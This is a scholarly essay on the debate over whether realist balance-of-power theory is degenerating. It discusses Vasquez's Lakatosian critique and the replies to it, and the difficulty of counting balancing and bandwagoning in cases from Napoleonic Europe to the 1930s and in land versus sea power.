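Waltz denied that realist theories form a single family that can be judged together. 陳 (2003), in *現實主義典範的進步或退化*, a Chinese-language study of the exchange, describes his reply in detail. Morgenthau treated power as an end in itself, whereas in Waltz's theory it is only a means to survival. Older realists explain events by what states do, while Waltz explains them by the structure within which states act. On this view, Vasquez cannot cite Morgenthau's doubts about balancing, or Schweller's return to Morgenthau's assumptions, as evidence that structural realism contradicts itself.

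Waltz also argued that a theory's first task is to explain, and that contrary facts alone do not overturn one. Economists keep the theory that competitive markets tend towards equilibrium, although real markets are seldom in equilibrium. He argued that international systems likewise tend strongly towards balance but seldom reach it. He thought the theory could also explain what happens to a state that acts against it. Mussolini should have balanced against Germany but joined Hitler, and Italy lost control of its own policy.

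In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer similarly takes Waltz's theory to rest on the assumption that states often ignore balance-of-power logic and that the system punishes them when they do. If so, a list of states that failed to balance is not evidence against Waltz until someone has recorded what happened to them afterwards. A historian could do this, and some cases would fit the theory poorly. Bavaria gained territory by joining Napoleon, changed sides shortly before his defeat at Leipzig in 1813, and survived as a kingdom until 1918. But Waltz never specified how often punishment must follow or how soon, so it is unclear how many such cases would refute him.

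Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, objected to Vasquez's use of Lakatos's model, replying that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected it. He added that the model, as Vasquez interprets it, would justify abandoning most, if not all, social science theory. He also thought that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement for degeneration. In Walt's view, scholars who share an approach should dispute one another's findings, and a field without such disputes would be less likely to discover its errors. Finally, he complained that Vasquez had ignored much of the relevant research, including some of Walt's own.

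Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, accepted Lakatos's standard and claimed to meet it. They wrote that their argument explains more than Waltz's theory, remains simple, and does not contradict the theory's core. They have a good case that their revision increased the number of findings that could refute the theory, which is the opposite of what Vasquez alleges. Europe was multipolar both before 1914 and in the 1930s, so multipolarity cannot explain why states allied so differently in the two periods. A theory that permits either chain-ganging or buck-passing in any multipolar system rules out very little, whereas one that expects chain-ganging only when leaders believe that attackers have the advantage rules out much more. The two world wars cannot confirm the revised theory, though, because the new variable was introduced to tell those cases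 apart. The claim to progress therefore depends on the "new domains" to which they say the argument extends successfully.

Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, welcomed the attempt to use Lakatos but argued that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria. They also accused Vasquez of confusing the neorealist research program with the proposition that balancing is a common foreign policy. In Lakatos's terms, anarchy and the wish to survive could belong to the program's hard core, while the proposition about balancing belongs to its protective belt. Neorealists could then give up the proposition and keep the program, because a state that wants to survive may sensibly hide rather than balance.

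This defence is logically sound, but it means the program implies little about what states will do. Vasquez reports that the Elmans' earlier article treated only "other-regarding" conduct, in which states do not act from self-interest, as clearly contrary evidence. A count of alliances is unlikely to include many cases of such conduct.

Schweller (1997) argued in *New Realist Research on Alliances* that the newer work refined Waltz's proposition without refuting it. In his account, researchers had added characteristics of individual states, such as their aims, to turn a theory of international politics into one of foreign policy. He wrote that history shows states both balance and bandwagon, so the useful question is under what conditions they do each. A writer on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, who had reassessed Waltz's book with Stacie Goddard, later supported the view that the theories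 are compatible. In that reading, the pressures of anarchy only "shape and shove" states, and Walt's balance of threat is consistent with Waltz.

Schweller's question is more useful than the one about overall frequency, but his reply is milder than his 1994 article, which rejected Waltz's premise that states put security first. If anarchy only pushes states in a general direction, Waltz's theory does not predict what share of them will balance, so neither Walt's count nor Schweller's could have shown the theory to be wrong.

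### Legro and Moravcsik's objection

Two years later, Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, agreed with much of Vasquez's analysis but denied that balancing is a strong test of realism, because more than one theory predicts it. For example, Britain and France went to war with Germany in 1939. A realist can explain this by German power, but others could explain it by the nature of the Nazi regime or by what British and French leaders had come to believe about Hitler. Recording the case as balancing does not show which explanation is right.

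Legro and Moravcsik name three rivals to realism. Liberal theories explain what states do by states' preferences, which come from domestic and transnational society. Institutionalist theories emphasise international institutions, norms and information. "Epistemic" theories emphasise shared beliefs about how to reach a goal. They charge that many recent realists had explained awkward cases by borrowing from these rivals while keeping the realist name. What remained was "minimal realism", which assumes little more than anarchy and rational states, and the rivals can accept both assumptions.

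Legro and Moravcsik think that research advances by refining theories, so they do not object to balance of threat merely for being a revision. They also agree with Walt that disagreement among realists is not in itself a sign of degeneration. For them, whether an alliance supports realism would depend on why governments felt threatened. If governments feared the Soviet Union because of its armies, the evidence favours realism. If they feared it because of communist ideology, the same alliances favour one of realism's rivals. The rate of balancing, whether high or low, would therefore neither vindicate nor refute realism.

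They also differ from Vasquez over the remedy. They want to rebuild realism on three assumptions that emphasise conflict and material power, and to test it against its rivals instead of against other versions of itself. In a footnote they misread Vasquez as saying that no alternative to realism exists. He had complained that scholars ignored the alternatives, and that scholarly inertia benefited the dominant approach.

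### A family of theories and its members

Vasquez's argument is much stronger against realism as a family than against any one realist theory. Suppose one theory predicts that states will most often respond to a rising power by balancing, a rival predicts bandwagoning, and a third predicts hiding. If researchers find that states most often hide, two of the theories have failed, and the researchers have learned something about states. But a scholar who counts all three as realism could have claimed a success whatever the researchers found, so that success is not evidence for realism.

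Vasquez writes that any one version of realism may prove false while the paradigm lives on, and he concedes in a footnote that Christensen and Snyder's proposition is falsifiable in principle. His article gives good reason to distrust the statement that history supports realism, but much less reason to reject the separate claims that states balance against threats, or that they bandwagon when they want more than they have. Researchers can test both claims if they measure threat and ambition without looking at which side each state took.

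Whether realism appears to be degenerating also depends on which theories are grouped together. Vasquez groups Morgenthau, Waltz, Walt and Schweller because they share the assumptions that nation-states are the most important actors, that domestic and international politics differ sharply, and that international politics is a struggle for power and peace. Waltz would separate Morgenthau's theory from his own. A critic who includes more theories will find more contradictions, much as a scholar who includes more neutral states will find less balancing. Still, realists have weak grounds for objecting to a broad grouping when they present a revision as a refinement of Waltz, or as truer to the realist tradition than he was.

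### Did balance of threat predict anything new?

The charge against Walt in particular depends on whether his theory predicted anything beyond the cases that prompted it. Vasquez judged the theory by Walt's 1987 book and does not cite his 1988 article, which applied it to four states outside his main Middle Eastern survey. Walt's reply does cite the article, so the complaint that Vasquez overlooked research has some substance.

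Walt explained choices that the four states had already made, but those choices could still count in Walt's favour under a standard that the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed in 1973. Zahar argued that a fact can count as novel if the theorist did not use it to construct the theory. When Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, astronomers had known about the irregularity for more than half a century, and physicists still took the explanation as strong support for his theory. The four states' choices are weaker support for Walt's theory, because he selected the cases himself and had to judge how threatening each power had seemed.

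Events since the end of the Cold War make a better test, because Walt had published the theory before they happened. The absence of a military coalition against the United States is hard to explain with a theory based on power alone. Balance of threat can explain it if the other major states did not feel seriously threatened, but scholars disagree about whether they did. And if Russia and China had allied against Washington in 2003, a defender of Walt could have cited the invasion of Iraq as the reason. The test is therefore weak, because the theory could have passed it either way.

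Northern Europe provides a clearer case. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Both allied with the most powerful state against a weaker neighbour that they feared more. Walt's theory leads one to expect this, but Waltz's argument that states free to choose join the weaker coalition does not. Vasquez could still object that these accessions repeat the Cold War pattern that Walt set out to explain in 1987. They are new events of a familiar kind, and so hardly unexpected facts in Lakatos's sense. Balance-of-threat theory has therefore done better than Vasquez allowed, though it has not made a prediction as novel as that of Neptune's existence.

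### Does Lakatos's test suit the field?

Abe (2010), in *Beyond Lakatos*, argues that scholars of international relations rely on Lakatos too heavily. Abe agrees with Lakatos that researchers do not drop a theory at the first contrary fact, and the history of the field supports this. But Lakatos also expected a successful new theory to explain everything its predecessor had explained, and Abe doubts that theories of international relations replace one another this completely. Abe adds that many readers think Lakatos offered a rule for choosing between theories, when he meant only to keep a historical record of how rival programs were doing. If Abe is right, Vasquez's verdict was an interim assessment. It covered only about ten years of revisions, and Lakatos wanted to give a program time to develop.

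Waltz and Vasquez drew opposite conclusions from the philosopher Lakatos. Waltz later wrote, in a passage quoted on the website E-IR, that Lakatos "demolishes the notion that one can test theories by pitting them against facts". Waltz still offered Italy's fate under Mussolini as support for his own theory, although his reading of Lakatos, taken strictly, would leave no reason to count alliances.

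The demand for novel facts is also harder to meet in diplomatic history than in astronomy. A potential hegemon appears only once in several generations, and everyone who studies the earlier ones already knows the outcome. Researchers can still follow Vasquez's more modest recommendation, near the end of his article, to specify how realist and nonrealist explanations differ before assessing the evidence. For a count of balancing, this would mean writing the coding rule first and then applying it to cases that its author had not used, a practice Walt and Waltz could accept without accepting anything else in Lakatos.

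### The 2003 volume

Vasquez restated the charge at greater length in the expanded edition of his book *The Power of Power Politics* (1998). He and Colin Elman, one of his critics, then edited *Realism and the Balancing of Power* (2003), which reprinted the exchange, added Vasquez's answer to the replies, and brought in scholars who had not taken part in the original forum. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wrote about when a theory is falsified, and William Wohlforth about how to measure power. Jack Levy's chapter covered the concepts, propositions and research design of work on balancing, which determine the result of a count.

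The contributors did not settle the dispute. Charles Glaser called the evolution of structural realism "natural and necessary". Schroeder argued that realism works badly for international history "whether or not" it represents a degenerate research strategy, which separates the theory's fit with the record from its defenders' behavior. Elman and Vasquez closed the book with a dialogue. Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman also edited a wider collection, *Progress in International Relations Theory*, published the same year. Abe reports that in it Vasquez himself suggested that scholars need more than one framework for judging their theories.

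## Counts from diplomatic history

To classify a state's response to a dangerous power, a historian has to establish what the state's leaders wanted, when they made their choice and which power they feared. The evidence is mostly treaties, letters and reports of conversations, which were usually written for purposes other than informing historians.

Motive is the hardest of these to establish. In 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin replied that he saw no danger of Germany engulfing Europe, and that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. Schweller cites the exchange to show that states choose sides mainly according to their political goals. But Stalin was trying not to provoke Hitler, so he had reason to say this whatever he believed. Within two weeks his foreign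 minister gave the German ambassador an account of the conversation, which makes the record better evidence of what Stalin wanted Berlin to hear than of what he feared.

The choice of date can change the result even when the motive is clear. Emperor Leopold I of Austria secretly agreed with Louis XIV in 1668 to divide the Spanish empire between them. In 1671 he promised to stay neutral when Louis attacked the Dutch, and by the end of 1673 he was fighting France as an ally of the Dutch and Spain. A scholar could record bandwagoning in 1668, hiding in 1671 or balancing in 1673.

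Romania's case shows why the historian also has to identify which state was the main threat. Romania joined the Axis in 1940, and Schweller lists it among the states that bandwagoned with Hitler. He adds in a note that it wanted protection from Hungary, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union, which had taken Bessarabia from it that summer. If Romania feared Moscow more than Berlin, it was balancing by Walt's definition.

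### Walt's survey of the Middle East

Of Walt, Schroeder and Schweller, only Walt turned his cases into a count. He counted states' decisions to enter alliances. He identified 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, involving 86 such decisions, and classified the great majority as balancing. He included informal security cooperation as well as treaties, which allowed him to count the alliance between the United States and Israel, who have never signed a mutual defence treaty with each other.

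Walt starts from alliances, so his total leaves out states that stayed out of them, and hiding cannot lower the share that balanced. Counting each state's decision also gives large alliances more weight, since a pact among five states counts five times.

Walt wants to know what states prefer to do as well as what they do, so he identifies conditions in which they have little choice. He expects more bandwagoning from weak states, from states without available allies, and near the end of a war that one side has clearly won. Schweller doubts that a sample of threatened states can reveal preferences. He borrows the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's comparison of a state in mortal danger to a person in a burning house. Nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit, which tells an observer little about how people behave when there is no fire. For Schweller, the demanding test of balancing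 would be whether a state that no predator directly threatens still opposes one to protect its long-term security.

Walt did test one kind of gain, economic and military aid, and found that it had little effect by itself on how states chose their allies. This partly answers the complaint that he ignored profit, though a shipment of weapons is a much smaller gain than territory taken from a neighbour.

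### Schroeder's survey of Europe

Schroeder's 1994 article, *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, covers Europe from 1648 to 1945 and sorts states' responses to danger into self-help, hiding, bandwagoning and transcending. Self-help means using a state's own power, alone or together with other states, to deter, compel or otherwise control an opponent. In practice, Schroeder treats it as balancing. Hiding includes declaring neutrality, ignoring the danger and seeking another state's protection without promising to fight for that state. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side for protection or reward, even if the state that joins loses some independence.

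Transcending, which has no counterpart in Walt, means trying to remove the source of conflict through agreed rules or institutions so that the threat does not return. The small German states came close to this in 1785. Emperor Joseph II had hoped to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, and the small states appealed to imperial law to restrain the strong.

Schroeder often finds motives other than balancing behind apparent balancing coalitions. England's part in the War of the Spanish Succession is a standard example of resistance to Louis XIV, but Elman and Elman cite pages where Schroeder says that England entered the war for imperial, colonial and commercial gains. William III had earlier made a deal with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance. Schroeder also argues that most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713 because they knew they could not fight it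 on equal terms. He writes that smaller powers joined Russia after Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, mainly for a share of Sweden's empire.

Schroeder describes patterns, and his method could not have produced percentages because he had no fixed list of states and crises from which to calculate them. States also changed their response in the middle of a war, and there is no obvious way to count instances of hiding. Prussia stayed out of the wars against France from 1795 to 1806, and a scholar could count this as one decision, eleven annual decisions, or a new decision each time another government asked for help. Schroeder can therefore claim that balancing was the exception, but he cannot say whether it made up 10% or 40% of responses.

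### Schweller's cases of gain

Most of the examples in Schweller could not have entered Walt's sample, because the states in them were not under threat. In 1500 Ferdinand of Aragon joined Louis XII of France to take the kingdom of Naples from its ruler. In 1508 France, Spain and Austria formed the League of Cambrai to divide Venice's lands. In 1513 Henry VIII joined the stronger side against France and Venice, hoping to acquire provinces in northern France. In the First World War, Japan joined the Allies because it wanted German possessions in Asia, and Romania entered after a Russian victory over Austria.

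Counting unthreatened states only when they join another state for gain raises the share of bandwagoning, because every added case is a bandwagoner. Suppose that 16 of 20 threatened states balance and 4 bandwagon. Adding 10 unthreatened states that joined an aggressor for spoils lowers the share of balancers from 80% to 53%, even though the threatened states' behavior has not changed.

A fair version of the wider count would also include unthreatened states that opposed the predator and states that could have joined it for gain but declined. In 1940, General Franco discussed entering the war on Hitler's side in return for Gibraltar and French territory in North Africa, but then stayed out. Schweller collected cases of states that joined for gain, which is enough to show that this kind of bandwagoning happened often and mattered. He would also have needed to count the states that declined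 to show that it was more common than balancing.

### The wars against France, 1792–1815

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France are the most disputed case, because France came close to dominating Europe and nearly every state had to respond more than once.

| Date | Main moves |
|---|---|
| 1792–93 | France declares war on Austria, then on Britain, the Dutch Republic and Spain. Prussia fights beside Austria. |
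| 1795–97 | Prussia makes peace and stays neutral until 1806. Spain makes peace and then allies with France. Austria makes peace and receives Venice. |
| 1798–1801 | Britain, Russia, Austria and the Ottoman Empire fight France. Russia withdraws. Austria makes peace after defeats at Marengo and Hohenlinden. |
| 1803–05 | Britain resumes the war. Bavaria allies with France in August 1805. Austria and Russia fight France and lose at Austerlitz in December. |
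| 1806 | Prussia accepts Hanover from Napoleon. Bavaria and other German states join his Confederation of the Rhine. Prussia goes to war in October and loses at Jena. |
| 1807 | Russia loses at Friedland and allies with France. |
| 1808–09 | Spaniards rise against France after Napoleon removes their king. Austria attacks France and loses at Wagram. |
| 1812 | Austria and Prussia send troops to support Napoleon's invasion of Russia. |
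| 1813 | Prussia, Austria and finally Bavaria join Russia and Britain against France. |

Schroeder emphasises that the First Coalition formed when France looked weak and had lost its main allies, and that other states began to avoid France or join it once its armies proved formidable. A theory of balancing predicts the reverse. In his account, the later wars broke out largely because Napoleon would not leave his neighbours alone even when they tried to hide from him or work with him.

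Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, build on Schroeder's history. They consider Napoleon at least as great a threat to the system as the Soviet Union was between 1945 and 1989, and find that states balanced against the Soviet Union but not against him. Conditions for balancing against Napoleon seemed favourable, since they judge that France's opponents had far greater resources, that the danger was unmistakable and that military technology favoured defenders. They attribute the failure to balance to Napoleon's combination of threats and rewards, which became more persuasive with each victory.

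Daniel Whiteneck defends the balancing interpretation in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*. He starts in 1792 instead of 1798 and argues that states made terms with France because it had beaten them. Their combined resources were greater than France's but hard to use. Britain could not immediately land an army large enough to fight France, and Russia was at the other end of the continent, separated from France by smaller powers that were reluctant to let its army through. He thinks the continental states preferred to resist throughout and did so whenever Britain gave them enough help.

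| Move | Schroeder | Schweller | Rosecrance and Lo | Whiteneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Coalition, 1792–97 | Opposition to a France that looked weak | Not among his main cases | Before their period | Balancing against a bid for hegemony |
| German states join France, 1805–06 | Bandwagoning | Voluntary bandwagoning for territory | Part of the failure to balance | Coercion after Austria's defeat |
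| Russia allies with France, 1807 | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning after defeat, encouraged by rewards | Part of the failure to balance | Submission by a defeated power |
| Final coalition, 1813 | Napoleon had made hiding and bandwagoning unsafe | Same explanation, with late joiners "piling on" | Balancing, but only after France's defeat in Russia | Long-standing resistance that had become practicable |

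Whiteneck proposes a usable test, writing that the bandwagoning interpretation would be persuasive if states had come to terms with France before war threatened or battles took place. He lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. Five followed defeats in battle and two followed invasion or occupation, which supports his case against bandwagoning. The other three are Spain's submission to a threat of invasion, Russia's withdrawal under Tsar Paul, and a Prussian departure in 1800 over Poland. The Prussian entry is odd because Prussia was not in the coalition of those years.

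A list of departures also omits states that joined France without first opposing it. Whiteneck places Bavaria's move after Austria's defeat, but Bavaria signed its alliance on 24 August 1805, more than three months before Austerlitz. Schweller reports that Napoleon promised to seize every occasion to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling house, and that Bavaria promised 20,000 troops. Prussia had been at peace with France for a decade when it accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king. Both cases look like bandwagoning by Whiteneck's test.

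Bavaria may also have feared Austria, which had tried to acquire it in 1785 and invaded it in September 1805. If Bavaria's rulers feared Austria more than France, they were balancing in Walt's sense by allying with Napoleon. Baden's motive is also unclear. The preamble to its treaty with France states that renewed war threatened the independence of the German states. The historian R. B. Mowat, whom Schweller follows, dismisses this as a pretext and points to the land that Baden had gained with French support in 1802–03. Mowat is probably right, since governments seldom admit to greed in a treaty. But the earlier gains show only that Baden had profited from France, and its ruler could have wanted both land and safety.

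Whiteneck's strongest evidence is Austria, which made peace after losing in 1797, 1801 and 1805 but went back to war within a few years each time. A government that preferred to side with the winner would hardly have done this. Schroeder's interpretation better fits the years after Austria's next defeat, in 1809, when the emperor married his daughter to Napoleon and Austria remained France's ally until 1813.

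To explain the alternation, Whiteneck models the choice as a game between France and one continental state, ranking that state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In both versions of the game, France does better by threatening punishment than by offering a reward, whatever the other state does. Faced with that threat and without active British leadership, the state gets 2 by staying out of the coalition and 1 by joining, so it stays out. If it has British money and troops behind it, it gets 4 by joining and 1 by staying out, so it joins.

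Whiteneck says that joining a British-led coalition was the continental states' dominant strategy, meaning their best choice whatever France did. This is inconsistent with his own figures, in which a state offered a reward by France gets 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining, even with British leadership. His argument therefore depends on Napoleon's rewards being poor, as he believes they were. That is doubtful for Bavaria, whose ruler became a king in 1806, and for Russia, which Napoleon encouraged to expand into Finland and European Turkey.

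British leadership raises a further problem of motive because Britain paid its allies. Whiteneck reports payments of £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812, and offers them as proof of Britain's commitment. But Schweller treats Louis XIV's subsidies as rewards that attracted bandwagoners, so a consistent coder would have to ask whether Austria fought France partly for British money. Britain's allies may well have wanted to fight but lacked the means, though the payments alone are not enough to determine their motives.

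### Does fighting back count?

A state that resists an invasion opposes the dangerous power, but it has not necessarily chosen to balance. Almost any state with an army will fight when the alternative is conquest. If every act of self-defence counts as balancing, the count rises whenever an aggressor attacks another country that fights back. Schroeder and Schweller both stress how often Napoleon forced war on governments that had been trying to accommodate him. Schweller concludes that Napoleon, by attacking allies and neutrals, created the coalition that Britain had failed to create.

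A stricter rule would require a state to join an alliance or begin fighting before the dangerous power attacks it. Britain in 1803, Austria and Russia in 1805, and Austria in 1809 would still count as balancers, but Spain in 1808 and Russia in 1812 would not. Austria would also no longer count as a balancer in the First Coalition, because France declared war on it first. Prussia in 1806 is harder to classify. It sent Napoleon an ultimatum, but only after French pressure had left it, in Schroeder's view, to choose between total dependence and fighting for its life.

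A drawback of the strict rule is that it would classify some states as passive only because the attack came first. Such a state may have seen the attack coming and been preparing in secret, or waiting for an ally whose army was not ready. Schweller's "piling on" reclassifies states that joined late in a war, when victory was certain. He includes Austria and Spain in 1813–14. The label suits neither very well, because Spaniards had been fighting France since 1808, and Austria entered in August 1813, two months before Napoleon's decisive defeat at Leipzig.

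Alliances made after defeat are also hard to classify. Whiteneck says that Spain did not bandwagon because its choice to "join or die" was not free. That follows if bandwagoning has to be voluntary, as Schweller sometimes insists, but Walt defines it as giving in to a threatening power, which would include Spain. Whiteneck has shown that many states joined France under duress, and this weakens the case that states bandwagon for gain but not the case that they bandwagon in Walt's sense.

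### The 1930s

The response to Nazi Germany is better documented, and scholars have coded it in at least as many ways. Vasquez asked whether Britain and France were passing the buck, balancing slowly or appeasing Germany, and the answer depends partly on which evidence the historian uses. Britain rearmed from the mid-1930s while making concessions to Hitler, so a scholar who counts internal balancing can date its resistance several years before the guarantee to Poland in March 1939. A scholar who counts only alliances will find a long delay. To call the delay buck-passing, the historian also needs evidence that British leaders expected France or the Soviet Union to bear the burden of resisting Germany. Evidence that they hoped to avoid war altogether would suggest appeasement.

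Schweller instead lists France with Czechoslovakia, Austria, Romania and Yugoslavia as weak states that bandwagoned with Hitler. He thinks Nazi sympathisers within the state and society made the decision easier in every case except Romania's. France declared war on Germany in September 1939, so the label makes sense only for the government that collaborated after the defeat of 1940. The label is equally awkward for Czechoslovakia, which had an alliance with France and mobilised its army in September 1938, but gave way when France and Britain agreed at Munich to the loss of its border regions. A historian who treats the mobilisation as the moment of decision would count Czechoslovakia as balancing.

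Hungary is a clearer case of joining for gain. It received part of southern Slovakia after Munich, joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, received the rest of Ruthenia in March 1939, and left the League of Nations that April. Germany's victories of May 1940 left French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed, and Japan dropped its neutral policy and sided with the Axis later that year.

According to Schroeder, Germany's growing power and success generally encouraged governments to accommodate it, until the war turned against Germany and they changed sides. This pattern describes Romania and Hungary well, but it fits Britain less well, since Britain fought on after France fell, when Germany's success was at its height.

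### The Elmans and Schroeder

Elman and Elman disputed nearly everything that Schroeder inferred from his finding that states seldom balance. They argued that he had confused Waltz's theory with neorealism as a whole. Robert Gilpin's theory of power transition, which they count as neorealist, predicts long periods in which one state dominates and others see no point in challenging it, so French supremacy between 1799 and 1813 is consistent with it. They also argued that Waltz expects some balancing to fail, because states in a multipolar system may leave the balancing to others ("buck-passing") and because domestic politics can override outside pressure.

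The Elmans' objection to Schroeder's use of motives matters more for coding. Waltz assumes that states seek survival and predicts their behaviour from that. The Elmans argue that only the predicted behaviour can be tested, so a historian who shows that a government wanted something else has not refuted the theory. On this reasoning, Schroeder should have counted England's role in the War of the Spanish Succession as balancing, because England fought France, whatever its commercial aims. The argument would help Waltz more than Walt, whose categories depend on what states feared.

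The Elmans also read Schroeder's cases as evidence for the broader neorealist approach. In their reading, states hid or bandwagoned because of their position and the dangers around them, and seldom because of domestic politics. The one clear exception they found in his article was England's entry into the Nine Years War against Louis XIV in 1689.

Schroeder's reply was short and irritable. He said he would not seriously contest the charge that he had misdescribed neorealism, but he rejected the claim that his history supported it. If neorealism requires only that states look after themselves and respond to their surroundings, he wrote, it is true by definition, because an entity that did otherwise would not be a state. He argued that the Elmans had protected the approach from historical evidence by making it useless to historians. He quoted the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict, "Not even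 wrong", declared victory and said he would not discuss neorealist theory in that journal again. He added that several historians had written to him about the article and none had criticised its historical interpretations.

Schroeder makes the stronger case about neorealism in general. The Elmans are right that the motives he describes cannot refute Waltz directly, but they concede that his evidence is a problem for Waltz's expectation that states will tend to balance. They also concede that testing this expectation against three centuries of history was fairer than testing it against a single event. They suggest adding variables to the theory or working out the conditions in which it applies.

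### From cases to a frequency

Close study of individual cases can establish the order of events, for example by dating Bavaria's treaty. It can also narrow down a motive and refute a claim that states always balance or never bandwagon for gain. To measure how often states do either, researchers need a rule for choosing cases, set before anyone knows the outcomes. Historians tend to write about states that did something dramatic, so a survey built from their books will include too few states that kept quiet.

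Even a clear rule can give very different results depending on the dates chosen. One such rule is to count how many of Austria, Prussia and Russia were fighting France on a given date. Two of the three were fighting France in 1793, 1799, late 1805 and early 1807, one in the spring of 1809, and all three in the autumn of 1813. Those six dates, all during continental wars, give a total of 12 out of a possible 18, or 67%. On any date in 1802, 1804, 1808 or 1811, none of the three was fighting France.

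Counting years at war gives a result in between. By Whiteneck's figures, Britain fought France for 22 years, Russia for 13.5, Austria for 13 and Prussia for 8. On average, the three continental powers fought France for 52% as long as Britain did. Their figures include the years when France had attacked them first.

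## Counts of coalitions against the leading power over centuries

Jack Levy and William Thompson's *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005) applies one rule to five centuries instead of relying on the most memorable wars. It compares the share of military capabilities held by Europe's leading land power, judged by the size of its army, with the alliances that other great powers formed. They found that other great powers tended strongly to ally against the leader when it held a third or more of the system's capabilities, but not when it held less.

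Levy and Thompson ask a narrower question than Schroeder does, because they look only at great powers. Their count leaves out Bavaria, Baden and most of the other small states that joined Napoleon. Schroeder could therefore be right that most states hid from a dangerous power or joined it, while Levy and Thompson are right that the great powers combined against the strongest leaders.

The rate of balancing depends heavily on the threshold, meaning the share of capabilities a leader must hold for a period to count. In an invented example, a scholar divides several centuries into 100 periods of equal length. The leader holds at least a third of the system's capabilities in 25 of them, and rivals form a coalition in 20 of those. In the other 75 the leader is weaker, and rivals form a coalition in 15. The rate of balancing is then 80% above the threshold and 35% over all the periods. If the scholar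 lowers the threshold to a quarter, and this brings in 25 more periods with 5 coalitions, the rate above the threshold falls to 50%. The 80% would support the claim that states balance against a potential hegemon, but the 35% would be weak support for the broader claim that they balance against any leader.

How dominant a state is with a third of the total also depends on the number of great powers. With three of equal size, each holds a third and none is dominant. With five, a leader at the threshold has twice the strength of its average rival, and with eight it has three and a half times as much. A threshold that fits Europe, which usually had five or more great powers, may not fit a system with fewer.

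Army size is a convenient measure because historians can estimate it for distant centuries, but it can identify the wrong state as the leading power. Russia had the largest army in Europe for much of the nineteenth century and still lost the Crimean War, partly because it could not move and supply its troops. Armies also grow in response to coalitions. France ordered its mass conscription in August 1793, when it was already at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain and Spain. A scholar who records the coalition and the enlarged army in the same period may wrongly conclude that the army provoked the coalition.

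A count of coalitions also needs a rule for whom each alliance opposed, because governments often avoided naming the opponent. In 1668 England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden publicly offered to help France and Spain make peace, and secretly agreed to fight France if Louis XIV refused. The Anglo-Russian agreement of 1907 dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet and did not mention Germany, yet historians commonly treat it as a step towards the coalition that fought Germany in 1914. Scholars who use only the published text will miss some balancing, but relying on later wars risks circular reasoning, since alliances that never led to a war against the leader are less likely to be recorded as opposing it.

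### Leading land powers and leading sea powers

States do not show the same tendency to balance against the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared the European system with the global maritime system over the last five centuries. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, the coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

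Levy and Thompson's explanation starts from the premise that governments most want to protect their territory and political institutions. A large army can invade and occupy a country, depose its rulers and impose a new political order, but a navy can do much less of this. Sea powers usually keep smaller armies and build fleets to protect and expand trade. Levy and Thompson accept that other countries may resent a sea power's control of markets and terms of trade, but they think this resentment is slight compared with the fear of invasion. They quote the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on people's social and political freedom.

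Levy and Thompson still expect sea powers to threaten one another, more than they threaten the leading land powers. The three wars that England and the Dutch Republic fought between 1652 and 1674 fit this expectation. They also expect a leading sea power to resist, as Britain often did, any state that might take control of the European continent, since such a state would have the resources to challenge it at sea.

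On this account, great powers have three reasons to side with the leading sea power. They may want help against the dominant land power or another rival, access to the leading economy and its trading system, or a share of the spoils of an expected victory. Walt would class alliances made for protection as balancing, while Schweller would class those made for spoils, and perhaps those made for economic gain, as bandwagoning. The count shows that great powers allied with the sea power more often than against it, but not which motive was most common.

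Some alliances count both as balancing against the leading land power and as joining the leading sea power, so the two results are compatible but not independent evidence. In 1813, for example, Austria, Prussia and Russia fought Napoleon on Britain's side. A scholar counting responses to the leading land power will record three states balancing, and a scholar counting responses to the leading sea power will record the same three joining it.

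A single agreement can also count as siding with the leading power on land and opposing the leading power at sea. When Charles II agreed to help Louis XIV attack the Dutch, he joined the leading land power against the state that Levy and Thompson name as the leading sea power of the seventeenth century. Russia did something similar in 1807, when it allied with Napoleon and agreed to close its ports to British trade.

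Leading sea powers did sometimes face coalitions. During the American War of Independence, France and Spain fought Britain as allies, and Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British interference with their shipping. The result is therefore a difference in how often coalitions formed, and a scholar looking for examples of resistance to British naval power will find several.

Levy and Thompson argue that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is not a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. In their view, the theory's claims about balancing apply to Europe, and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems, but not to the global maritime system. If the United States succeeded the Dutch Republic and Britain as the leading maritime power, the theory gave no reason to expect a coalition against it.

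### Blagden's objections

David Blagden challenged Levy and Thompson's argument in an exchange with them, *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory* (Blagden, Levy and Thompson 2011). He objected that they had left out rearmament, confused the effect of being an island with the effect of having a strong navy, and coded the United States as a sea power although it also leads on land.

Counts that leave out rearmament (internal balancing) may miss more balancing against sea powers than against land powers. A state threatened by a neighbour's army gains a great deal from an ally on that neighbour's other side. Allies without ships are less useful against a distant fleet, and a government may do better to build warships of its own. Germany began a large naval programme in 1898 under Admiral Tirpitz, who wanted a fleet strong enough to make war too risky for Britain. Germany formed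 no alliance for the purpose, so a count of coalitions omits the best-known challenge to British naval supremacy. A scholar would have to count warships as well as treaties to show that states tolerate leading sea powers.

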